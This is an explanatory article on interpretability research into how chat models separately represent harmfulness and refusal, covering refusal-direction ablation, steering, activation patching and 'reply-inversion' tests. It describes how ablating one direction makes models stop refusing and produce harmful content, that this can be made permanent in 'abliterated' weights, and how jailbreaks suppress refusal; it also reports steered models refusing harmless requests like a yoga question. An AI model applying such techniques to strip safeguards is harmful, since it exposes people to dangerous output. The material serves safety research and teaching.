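# Separate internal representations of harmfulness and refusal in language models

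## How researchers read and change a model's internal activity

Chat models are the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they refuse some of what people ask of them. Someone who wants help with something dangerous will usually get an apology and a sentence or two of explanation. Developers train this behavior in deliberately, but they do not specify how the model should bring it about, and it could do so in at least two quite different ways. The refusal might rest on a judgment that the request is harmful, the same judgment the model would draw on if a user simply asked whether the request was a bad idea. Or it might be closer to a reflex, in which certain signs of danger set off certain opening words and the rest of what the model has computed about the harm plays no part. ("Judgment" here means an internal state that separates harmful requests from harmless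 ones and can affect what the model does next. It implies nothing about feeling.)

A model that refuses by reflex and one that refuses because it judges a request harmful both give the same apology, but researchers can distinguish them by changing the model's internal activity. Removing a reflex could leave the judgment of harm intact, whereas if refusal depends on that judgment, damaging one should affect the other. Researchers have found a single direction in the model's internal activity whose removal stops refusals, and another, at a different point in the prompt, that tracks harmfulness. How much these findings prove depends heavily on how the measurements work.

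### From a request to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small open model such as Llama-3.1-8B. The list that the model holds for one token at one layer is an activation, and it usually runs to several thousand numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the running activation for a token as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out a rescaling step,

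activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that reworks each token's information separately. Layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, so what layer 10 writes is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. It therefore makes sense to look for a property at a given layer and to study separately what later layers do with it.

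Attention in these models lets a token's activation draw only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at the first word of a request therefore reflects very little of the request, while the activation at the last word can reflect all of it.

Before the user's text reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) prints a complete example for a Qwen model, with a question from a user who wants to learn soccer. It has a line describing the assistant, then a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The question mark at the end of the question is the last instruction token, and the markers between it and the reply are post-instruction tokens.

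The last instruction token and the last post-instruction token probably hold different information about a request, even though the model has read the whole request by both positions. A language model uses the activation at each token to predict the next one. At the last post-instruction token, the next one is the first word of the reply, so whatever leads the model to begin with "Sorry" or "Sure" must be present by then. The model doesn't need it yet at the last instruction token. The template tokens are also identical across prompts, so any difference between two requests at those positions must have arrived through attention. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures the refusal decision at a template token because that token is at the boundary between the prompt and the answer.

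Some behavioral evidence suggests that the template matters. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues observed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens are missing, even though the request is unchanged. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) argues more broadly that chat models' safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region. But models might refuse less without the template simply because they learned to refuse with it in place. The missing-token result is therefore a good reason to compare the two positions, but it doesn't establish what either one encodes.

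### Where refusal comes from

Every chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, much of it from the internet. That text includes dangerous material, and *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, attributes the risk to how easily a model can present it to anyone who asks. A base model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to decline requests.

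Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. According to *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), developers typically teach a model to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the kinds of replies people prefer more likely.

The order of these stages matters for the question of whether refusal is a judgment or a reflex. By the time refusal training begins, the base model has absorbed a great deal of writing about crime, injury and wrongdoing, so it may well be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones before it has any tendency to refuse them. Post-training could connect refusal to all of that knowledge or to one simple cue, because this kind of training scores replies and either connection would produce acceptable replies on the training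 examples. Copies of a model from before, during and after post-training help show which happened, but few developers release them. The research institute Ai2 does so for its OLMo-3 models, which is why Reblitz-Richardson chose OLMo-3 as the main subject.

### Finding a direction

Researchers usually look for a property as a direction, meaning a line through activation space along which the property varies. The simplest recipe is difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at one layer and one token position, average each set, and subtract:

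r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, for instance, average over 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and then scale the result to length 1. This method assumes that a straight line describes reasonably well how the model stores the property. Barez and colleagues treat that assumption as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others. They also warn that a direction that works for refusal may be only one of several structures that represent it.

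The subtraction cancels what the two sets of prompts have in common and keeps what differs on average. The sets should differ in harmfulness, but they may also differ in topic, length and style. If the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, refusal and harmfulness also vary together. Reblitz-Richardson instead contrasts requests that the model refuses with requests that it accepts, but in a well-behaved model this selects almost the same prompts as contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. With either contrast, the resulting direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or some other difference between the sets.

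The same prompts and the same subtraction yield different directions depending on which token the activations come from. A post-instruction token gives the refusal direction, and the last instruction token gives the harmfulness direction.

Researchers compare two directions by computing their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. They have to judge the result against a baseline, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson puts the typical cosine between unrelated directions at 0.012. Real activations are not spread evenly through the space, and when the random directions are drawn to match the actual spread, 95 percent of the cosines are below 0.070. A cosine of 0.1 in that setting would be a small overlap, but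 more than expected by chance.

### Removing, adding and swapping

A direction becomes more informative once experimenters change the model's activations along it and watch the output. Ablation takes an activation x and subtracts its component along the direction:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂·x measures how far x extends along it. Steering adds the direction, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

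x' = x + αr

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and at a post-instruction token the harmful prompts average (3, 1) and the harmless prompts average (1, 1). Then r = (2, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). The activation x = (3, 2) has a component of 3 along r̂, so ablation subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 2), which keeps whatever information is stored in the second coordinate.

In this example, both sets average 1 on the second coordinate, so after ablation both average (0, 1), and the averages at this token and layer are the same for harmful and harmless prompts. If a harm judgment survives, it is most likely somewhere else in the prompt. Suppose that at the last instruction token the harmful prompts average (2, 4) and the harmless ones average (2, 1). The difference is (0, 3), which is perpendicular to r. Ablating r at this token as well changes the averages to (0, 4) and (0, 1), which are as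 far apart as before. An experimenter could therefore remove the refusal direction everywhere and leave the harmfulness direction intact.

In practice, the two directions are seldom exactly perpendicular, so ablating one also removes part of the other. At a cosine of 0.1, the gap between the two averages would shrink by about half a percent, which hardly matters. At 0.7, it would shrink by nearly 30 percent, and it would be much harder to defend the claim that the judgment had survived intact.

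In the toy example, steering with α = 1 moves the harmless average from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which is the harmful average. With α = 5 it moves to (11, 1), far beyond anything in the example, and a real model's behavior at such an extreme may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Even a moderate push provides limited evidence. Barez and colleagues count successful steering as a sign that a direction influences behavior, but not as an explanation of how, because one push can shift several features together or work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Adding a random direction of the same length is a sensible control. If that changes the output just as much, the effect isn't specific to the chosen direction.

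Interchange patching stays closer to activity that the model really produces. The experimenter runs the model on two closely matched prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing among several other names for the technique. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is leads to "Paris", and one about the Colosseum leads to "Rome". If copying the activation at one layer and token from the first run makes the second answer "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

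Experimenters can also copy only part of an activation. In the toy case, copying the first coordinate of (3, 2) into (1, 1) gives (3, 1). Reblitz-Richardson does this with pairs of matched requests, copying larger and larger parts of the activity that represents moral content and measuring how much of the refusal signal moves with each. This kind of patching can show what information feeds a decision, which is more specific than showing whether someone can switch the decision off.

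### Readable, used and acted on

Someone who says a model "represents" harm could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that harmfulness can be read from a model's activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless, from the numbers in an activation. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain that information, unless the probe is flexible enough to have succeeded by memorizing. Researchers therefore retrain the probe on random labels and check that it does much worse. But the probe is separate from the model, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, makes the standard objection that its success reveals a correlation without showing that the model uses the property in its own predictions. *A Philosophical Introduction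 to Language Models* (2024) compares this to letters that fall into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

To show that a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change that information and see the output change. Probe accuracy alone can mislead in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the activity that correspond to the objects flipped the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count very well from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split language-model activations into many small features and removed different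 groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output substantially more than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

If removing a direction (ablation) doesn't change a model's behavior, the model may still use the property that the direction represents. It may have a second copy of that property or produce the same output in another way. Barez and colleagues make this point about ablation in general, and it applies to any experiment that removes a single harm direction.

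The claim that a model acts on its harm judgment goes further than the claim that it uses a harm signal, because a model may use the signal for some tasks and not others. It might use the signal to answer correctly when someone asks whether a request is dangerous, while its decision to help with that request depends on something else. Showing that the model acts on its judgment requires evidence that the signal affects how it responds to the request itself.

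The gap between recognizing harm and refusing also appears in models' ordinary behavior. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Like other multilingual models, it is more likely to comply with a harmful request in a lower-resource language than in English, even though harm is about as readable from its internal activity in one language as in another. In the middle of the network, the harm direction is nearly the same across languages, with a cosine of about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested models with incentives to go against their own moral judgments and found that whether they gave in varied with the post-training recipe. Whether pretraining also plays a part is still unknown. The direct test would apply one recipe to base models that differ only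 in their pretraining, but that experiment is still being planned.

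## The view that one removable control produces refusal

One explanation for the gap between recognizing harm and refusing is that refusal is close to a reflex. It would then depend on a thin refusal gate, a small, separable control that does little besides trigger a refusal when the model detects danger.

The main evidence for this view is an experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used models that are now old, but it is still the usual starting point for work on refusal.

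### One direction in 13 models

The team first tried to trace refusal to particular attention heads and neurons. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post that previewed the paper, this gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little understanding, so they turned to a simpler hypothesis. They proposed that many different harmful requests produce the same feature partway through the network, and that this feature puts the model in what the post calls a "should refuse" mode. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer.

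Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer and each post-instruction token. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request would give 160 candidates. They used a separate set of prompts to choose one direction per model. Removing the chosen direction had to stop refusals and leave responses to harmless prompts mostly unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusals.

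To test removal, they ablated the direction at every layer and every token while the model answered 100 harmful requests. They scored each reply once for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a separate classifier that judged whether the content was safe, because a model could drop the apology and still provide nothing harmful. To test addition, they added the direction at its natural size (α = 1) at a single layer while the model answered 100 harmless requests. This is a fairly mild intervention for a steering experiment.

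Both predictions held in every model. The unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Removing the direction made them mostly stop refusing and write harmful content, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

Ablation hardly changed the models' other abilities. On tests of academic knowledge, grade-school science and math word problems, the scores of five large models from the set moved by at most about 1.5 points, some up and some down. But all five lost between 1 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions, conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Some of its questions are close to subjects that chat models decline to discuss, so the direction may contribute to careful answers as well as to outright refusals.

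Anyone who has a model's weights can make the same change permanent. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later counted about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names.

The result has mostly held up on newer models of similar size. As a check, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeats both interventions on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and reports the expected changes in both models. But Reblitz-Richardson found an exception in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. No single direction turned more than 4 percent of its refusals into coherent answers.

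### From a removable direction to a thin gate

The experiment showed that a direction exists with certain effects. It takes an argument to get from there to a thin gate, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The direction is necessary for refusal, because models stop refusing without it.
2. It is sufficient, because adding it makes models refuse harmless requests.
3. It is one-dimensional, a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.
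4. It is cheap to remove, because the model's other abilities barely change.
5. So refusal comes from a small control that is separate from the model's understanding of harm.

The data are good evidence that the direction is necessary for refusals on safety grounds, at least in these 13 models. It seems less important when models decline for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ablated a direction derived from safety refusals in Gemma-2-9B. Refusals to help with crimes fell to zero, but 34 to 45 percent of refusals for reasons such as missing information or an ability the model lacks remained, so a model can also decline without this direction.

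The claim that adding the direction is sufficient to cause refusal also has good support. In the version of the experiment that the April 2024 post describes, the team chose each direction only for how well removing it stopped refusals, yet adding the same direction caused refusals. This strengthens the evidence because a direction could be necessary for refusal just because the model needs it to write apologies, for instance, but it would be surprising if adding such a direction made the model refuse a request for a reading list.

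A direction that represents harmfulness would also pass both tests if the model refuses every request it classifies as harmful. Removing the direction would stop refusals, and adding it would cause them. Necessity and sufficiency therefore show that the direction has a causal role in refusal, but not whether it represents harmfulness or triggers refusal directly.

The finding that a single direction controls refusal is weaker evidence that refusal is simple than it seems. Nanda later wrote that he had "basically considered it standard wisdom" that most concepts are single directions, so he had not expected the paper to be a big deal. If complex concepts usually have a single direction, finding one for refusal does little to show that refusal is simple. A single number can also summarize a complex process. A bank may reject a loan based only on a credit score, but that score depends on years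 of financial history. According to the post, the researchers did not know how models compute the direction from the text of a request, or how they turn it into the words of a refusal. A simple gate needs a simple input as well as a simple output, and this experiment measured only the output.

The best evidence for separability is that removing the refusal direction does little damage to the model's other abilities. This is partly a result of the search method, because the team had screened out candidates that disturbed responses to harmless prompts, but it is still informative that every model contained a direction that passed the screen. A more important limitation is that science questions and math problems test general ability and barely test the model's understanding of harm, which is what the conclusion is about. A model could still solve math problems after losing its ability to recognize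 dangerous requests. Ruling that out requires asking the refusal-ablated model about harm directly.

The data support the view that one direction has a strong causal role in refusal and that removing it reduces general ability only slightly. That this direction is separate from the model's knowledge of harm is an inference, and the way the team built the direction makes that inference hard to draw.

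### Harm and refusal in the same subtraction

Like any contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, this one could have picked up harm as well as refusal. Arditi and colleagues kept only the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless prompts that it answered, so harm and refusal overlapped almost completely.

Suppose one coordinate of an activation records harm and another records refusal. Activations average (1, 1) on harmful prompts that the model refuses and (0, 0) on harmless prompts that it answers. The difference is (1, 1), which is equal parts harm and refusal. Testing this direction on the model's behavior doesn't separate the two, because removing it removes some of the refusal coordinate and adding it adds some, and the team selected for those effects. The team recognized the problem. In their post, they make no claim about what the directions represent and allow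 that they might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person could interpret.

*ALTSTEER* (2026), a later proposal for getting models to offer safe alternatives, builds its refusal direction from harmful prompts only. It subtracts the average for those the model answers from the average for those it refuses. In the example this gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is refusal alone. Real prompts are unlikely to separate so cleanly. The harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder or better disguised, and if they average 0.6 on the harm coordinate, the subtraction gives (0.4, 1). This direction still contains some harm, but much less than an equal mix of harm and refusal.

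There is evidence both that the original direction represents harm and that it represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues extracted the direction from a chat model and found that activations along it already differed between harmful and harmless prompts in the matching base model. If refusal comes from post-training, the direction must have tracked something else first, most likely harm. But Joad and colleagues cite work by Connor Kissane and others which found that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, presumably because their training text includes people refusing things. The direction in a base model could therefore be an early form of refusal.

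Some older work also suggests that contrasting harmful and harmless prompts can pick up harm. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues contrasted harmful and harmless instructions in the model Vicuna 13B and called the results harmfulness directions. According to the April 2024 post, these directions still classified harmful requests correctly when adversarial text had sharply reduced the refusal rate. Adding one raised refusals of harmless requests by only 8 percentage points. These directions therefore tracked harm well but had a fairly weak effect on refusal, whereas the 2024 directions, which came from contrasting the same two kinds of prompt, had a very strong one. The method evidently doesn't determine which kind of direction a researcher will get.

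The best evidence that models have a general refusal signal comes from refusals that don't involve harm, such as when a model can't know the answer. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. Each has a near-copy that the model should answer, and subtracting the near-copy cancels most of the shared topic and wording. They tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with copies they had trained further on both types of refusal.

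The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals were similar. At the layer where they agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, far above what unrelated directions would give. The shared part seems to represent declining more than harm, since a knowledge refusal can be a response to a harmless request, such as one for a nonexistent person's phone number. A probe trained on safety refusals also recognized knowledge refusals 80 to 86 percent of the time, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals only 58 to 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues conclude that the models compute the decision to refuse first and the grounds for it in later layers.

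That sequence is close to what the gate view requires. If the 2024 direction consists mostly of the shared part, then it is a refusal control, and harm is only one of its possible triggers. But a cosine of 0.75 leaves a sizable remainder, which could well represent harm because the direction was built from harmful prompts.

### The yoga question

In one example from the 2024 paper, a user asks for three benefits that yoga has for physical health. The model normally lists three, but with the refusal direction added, it refuses and warns of a danger that nothing in the question suggests. The preview post has similar examples from Gemma 7B. When asked for five books on machine learning, the steered model answered that this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". When asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that gamification can be addictive.

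The model's mention of danger could be read as evidence that the direction represents harm rather than only triggering refusal. On this reading, adding the direction made the model register yoga as dangerous, and it refused for that reason.

But the gate view can plausibly explain the invented danger. Once a reply opens with "I cannot", a reason usually follows, and in the refusals that models learn from, that reason is usually harm. The gate might only start the refusal, and inventing a danger would then be the most likely way to continue it.

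If a single control produced refusal, the reason for refusing should stay much the same whichever refusal direction an experimenter adds. Joad and colleagues built 11 directions from 11 kinds of prompt that a model should decline or query, including hate speech, requests with missing details and questions that treat the model as a person with a body. At the chosen strength, adding any one of these directions made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92 percent of harmful prompts and at least 92 percent of harmless ones.

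Gemma's reasons for refusing harmful requests depended on which direction was used to steer it. With a direction built from questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's own limitations, such as being a program that can't act in the world. With a direction built from general safety prompts, every refusal cited harm, law or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. With the first direction, most of Qwen-7B's refusals and nearly half of Llama-3-8B's cited safety, possibly because the test requests were themselves harmful.

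Differences in topic could explain some of this, because prompts about hate speech and prompts about the model's body differ in more than the kind of refusal they lead to. The researchers therefore rewrote prompts to keep the subject but change the kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50, but two other rewritings of the safety prompts had no measurable effect. All three attempts to turn non-safety prompts into safety prompts slightly increased the number of refusals that cited safety, from 26 to between 30 and 33.

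This is evidence against the view that the direction is only a switch for refusal. A direction derived from harmful prompts seems to carry some of the grounds for refusing along with the refusal, and the mention of danger in the yoga reply probably came at least partly from that direction. The model may have judged yoga harmful, or it may have picked up a style of refusing that includes stock language about danger, while still representing yoga internally as harmless. The text of a refusal isn't enough to tell which happened, so researchers have to ask the steered model whether the request is harmful. When Zhao and colleagues did so, steering along the refusal direction mostly left the model's answer unchanged.

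### Llama-2 and its system prompt

The paper's own data pose a problem for the idea of a single control. Arditi and colleagues also tested refusal-ablated models on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with and without a system prompt, which is text a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Adding the default system prompt reduced the share of requests that produced harmful output from 79.9 to 22.6 percent for Llama-2 7B, from 61.0 to 6.9 percent for Llama-2 13B, and from 62.9 to 4.4 percent for Llama-2 70B. For Qwen 7B, the share barely changed, from 74.8 to 79.2 percent.

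Llama-2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content, while Qwen's contains little more than a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. Training may also have made one family follow such prompts more closely than the other. Either difference could help explain the gap.

Whatever the cause, the Llama-2 result counts against the view that the refusal direction alone prevents harmful answers. The direction was ablated in both conditions, yet adding a paragraph of instructions restored most of the safe behavior. The natural explanation is that the model was following the instructions. If so, some knowledge of harm survived the ablation and could still affect what the model wrote, because a model can only follow an instruction to avoid harmful content if it can tell which answers would be harmful.

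Another possibility, more compatible with the gate view, is that the system prompt may have made the model more reluctant in general, by a route that doesn't pass through the ablated direction. The preview post describes a study by Chujie Zheng and colleagues (2024) that fits this explanation. In several open models, system prompts hardly changed how well activations separated harmful from harmless requests, but they shifted the activations along a different direction that more directly affected the tendency to refuse. Llama-2 might then have two thin controls, only one of which ablation removed. Researchers could test this by giving the same refusal-ablated model, with the same system prompt, harmless requests that sound alarming. If it answers those and still holds back on the harmful ones, general reluctance can't be the explanation.

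## The view that models judge harm separately from deciding to refuse

If Llama-2 can follow an instruction to avoid harmful content after its refusal direction is removed, it must still have some way to distinguish harmful content. Zhao and colleagues argue that chat models encode how harmful a request is at the request's last token, and decide whether to refuse at the template tokens that follow. The two usually agree, but a model can also answer a request that it has encoded as harmful, or refuse one that it has encoded as harmless.

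This account is compatible with a thin refusal gate, because such a gate needs some sign of harm as input. It adds the claim that the model's judgment of harm exists whether or not the gate responds to it. The team posted the paper in July 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

### Requests that the model handles wrongly

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that models refuse less often when the post-instruction tokens are missing, which suggested that refusal is partly computed at those tokens. They therefore compared the activation at the last instruction token with the activation at the last token of the prompt, in chat models including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

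To find out what each activation represents, the team needed cases where harm and refusal come apart, so it sorted plain requests, with no adversarial wording, into four groups:

- harmful requests that the model refused
- harmless requests that it answered
- harmful requests that it answered
- harmless requests that it refused

The team used the refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones as reference clusters. At each layer, they measured which cluster was closer to the activations for requests the model handled wrongly. When the model answers a harmful request, the activation should lie near the refused harmful requests if it tracks harm, or near the answered harmless ones if it tracks refusal.

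At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused clustered with other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, both kinds of mistake clustered with requests that got the same response. The team also checked the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the request, but the last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in every model.

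The harmless requests that the model refused are stronger evidence for this view than the harmful requests that it answered. Models tend to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. If the activation at the last instruction token only reflected alarming words, these requests should have been grouped with the harmful ones, but they were grouped with the harmless ones. The harmful requests that the model answered could have been grouped with other harmful requests because of similar topics or phrasing, even if the model hadn't judged them at all.

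Reading harm from the request's final token also poses a technical problem, because the activation at a token reflects which token it is, and requests end with different tokens. If the harmless requests in a data set tend to end with a question mark and the harmful ones with a noun, the difference between their average activations reflects punctuation as well as harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined 75 training runs and found that in 71 of them the request's final token explained how far requests lay along the harm direction. Template tokens don't have this problem, since they are the same in every prompt.

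The signal probably includes more than punctuation, though. The same study corrected for punctuation by measuring each request against others with the same final token. The positions of requests along the harm direction still largely matched between pairs of models trained on the same data recipe, with an average correlation of 0.74 across most of the recipes. So the models share some further signal at that token, but the correlation doesn't establish that the signal is harm.

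Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The activation there may also track harm, but inaccurately. If the model misclassified the question about killing a process as a threat, it would refuse, and the activation would fall among those for harmful requests. The model would then have two estimates of harm, and the later, less accurate one would control the reply. Sorting activations into clusters can't rule this out.

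### Scoring harm and refusal separately

To compare harm and refusal request by request, Zhao and colleagues turned the clusters into scores, which they call beliefs:

belief = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to answered harmless requests

Similarity here means cosine similarity to the center of each cluster. The score represents the model's belief about harm at the last instruction token and its belief about refusal at the end of the prompt. "Belief" is a label for a position in activation space, and whether the label is apt depends on how that position affects the model's behavior.

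Suppose that at the last instruction token, a request has a similarity of 0.8 to the harmful cluster and 0.5 to the harmless one, so its harm score is 0.3. If the similarities at the end of the prompt are 0.4 and 0.7, its refusal score is −0.3. Zhao and colleagues would interpret these scores to mean that the model represents the request as harmful but is about to answer it.

Zhao and colleagues found that harm and refusal scores do not always move together, and that a model can represent a request's harmfulness correctly and still wrongly refuse or comply. The gap between the scores is widest for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Refusal scores for jailbreaks were negative overall, but harm scores stayed high for some kinds, which seem to work by suppressing refusal directly. For other kinds the harm score fell too, so the model may not have represented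 the request as harmful.

Harm scores for jailbreaks are harder to interpret than scores for plain requests. The clusters come from ordinary requests, and a jailbreak can be long and strange enough to resemble neither cluster. In some attacks, the user's message also ends with added text, so the last instruction token isn't part of the harmful request. A high harm score is still informative, because one would expect the disguise to lower it, but the meaning of a low score is less clear.

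Chua and colleagues reached a similar hypothesis about jailbreaks from the geometry of the harmfulness and refusal directions. They found that the two directions diverge only in certain layers, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. They suggest that some successful attacks push activations to where the refusal direction is weak, whether or not the harm signal is present.

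### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues next added the harmfulness direction while the models read harmless requests. The models began to refuse these requests, as they do when steered along the refusal direction. The two directions are different, since Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2. But if both cause refusals, the harmfulness direction might just be another refusal direction.

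The team's reply-inversion test distinguishes judging harm from refusing by linking them to opposite answers. Each prompt describes what a user wants to do and includes a question about whether this could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A model normally starts a helpful reply with "Certainly", while "No" resembles the start of a refusal. A direction that makes the model judge a request harmful should therefore push it toward "Certainly", while one that makes it refuse should push it toward "No".

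| Request in the question | Steering | Answer before | Usual answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No |

(A passage in the authors' forum summary has the expected answers reversed. The figure captions and the conference slides agree with the table.)

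The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction is related to harm. Adding it to a harmless request makes the model refuse, and adding it to a question about the same kind of request makes the model answer "Certainly". A direction that only promoted refusing words, or only promoted agreement, could produce just one of these results. A change in how harmful the model judges the request to be would explain both.

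The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. When the team added it to a question about whether a harmful request was harmful, the model's answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model more confident that the request was harmful. The change to "No" is therefore strong evidence that the refusal direction is not simply a second copy of the harmfulness direction.

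Zhao and colleagues also conclude that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm mostly unchanged, because the model still answers "No" for harmless requests. This doesn't follow as easily. The results for harmful requests show that the refusal direction pushes the model toward "No" even when "No" is the wrong answer. It would presumably do the same for a harmless request, so the model might still answer "No" even if it had come to judge the request harmful.

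Having the model answer "1" or "2" would make a change in its judgment easier to see, because neither answer resembles a refusal. Researchers could also reverse the question and ask whether the request is safe. A direction that promotes the word "No" would produce "No" for both questions, while a direction that changes the judgment would produce opposite answers.

### Whether "No" counts as a refusal

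When Zhao and colleagues summarized the paper on a forum, one reader objected that a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. The paper's figure for this test nevertheless labels the share of "No" answers a refusal rate. The reader thought the result might even weaken the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal, since adding the direction in this case did not produce a refusal.

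The authors replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's effects. They hypothesized that models learn during fine-tuning to refuse by using certain words, and that the direction mostly encodes a signal to produce those words. They called it an interesting open question whether models also represent the more abstract idea of declining. If the prompt did not ask for "Certainly" or "No", they expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

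If this interpretation is right, the refusal direction controls even less than the 2024 work suggested, because it affects how the model talks rather than whether it decides to help. That would explain the "No" answers about harmful requests. It fits less well with the finding by Joad and colleagues that refusal directions built from different kinds of prompt produce refusals with different reasons, since a signal for a few stock words should not affect the reasons given. Perhaps the direction encodes both the stock words and the reasons, and the forced choice between two words reveals only one of them.

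The overlap that Son and colleagues found between safety refusals and knowledge refusals doesn't show whether the refusal direction represents declining or the words used to decline, because both kinds of refusal use much the same words. A more direct test would be to train a model to decline in an unfamiliar way, such as returning an error code, and see whether its old refusal direction produces the code. If it does, the direction represents something closer to declining. If it produces an apology instead, the hypothesis about words looks right.

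### Results in other models

In 2026 Reblitz-Richardson extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model. At the last instruction token, harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harm direction. If the values follow a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would misclassify fewer than 1 request in 100. The cosine between the harm direction and the refusal direction, measured later in the prompt, was 0.16, so ablating the refusal direction would shrink the gap between the harmful and harmless averages by just over 1 percent.

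The steering results were less consistent. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding the harm direction flipped the model's judgment in 33 percent of replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, it initially flipped 23 percent. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the Llama test with a random direction of the same length as a control. This time the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly toward "safe", the opposite of the expected effect. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

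The result also depended on the strength of the push. An earlier attempt using the raw difference between the averages found no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the size of the push. A result that appears only at some strengths may still be correct, since a push can be too small to have an effect. But researchers can also keep adjusting the strength until they get the answer they expect.

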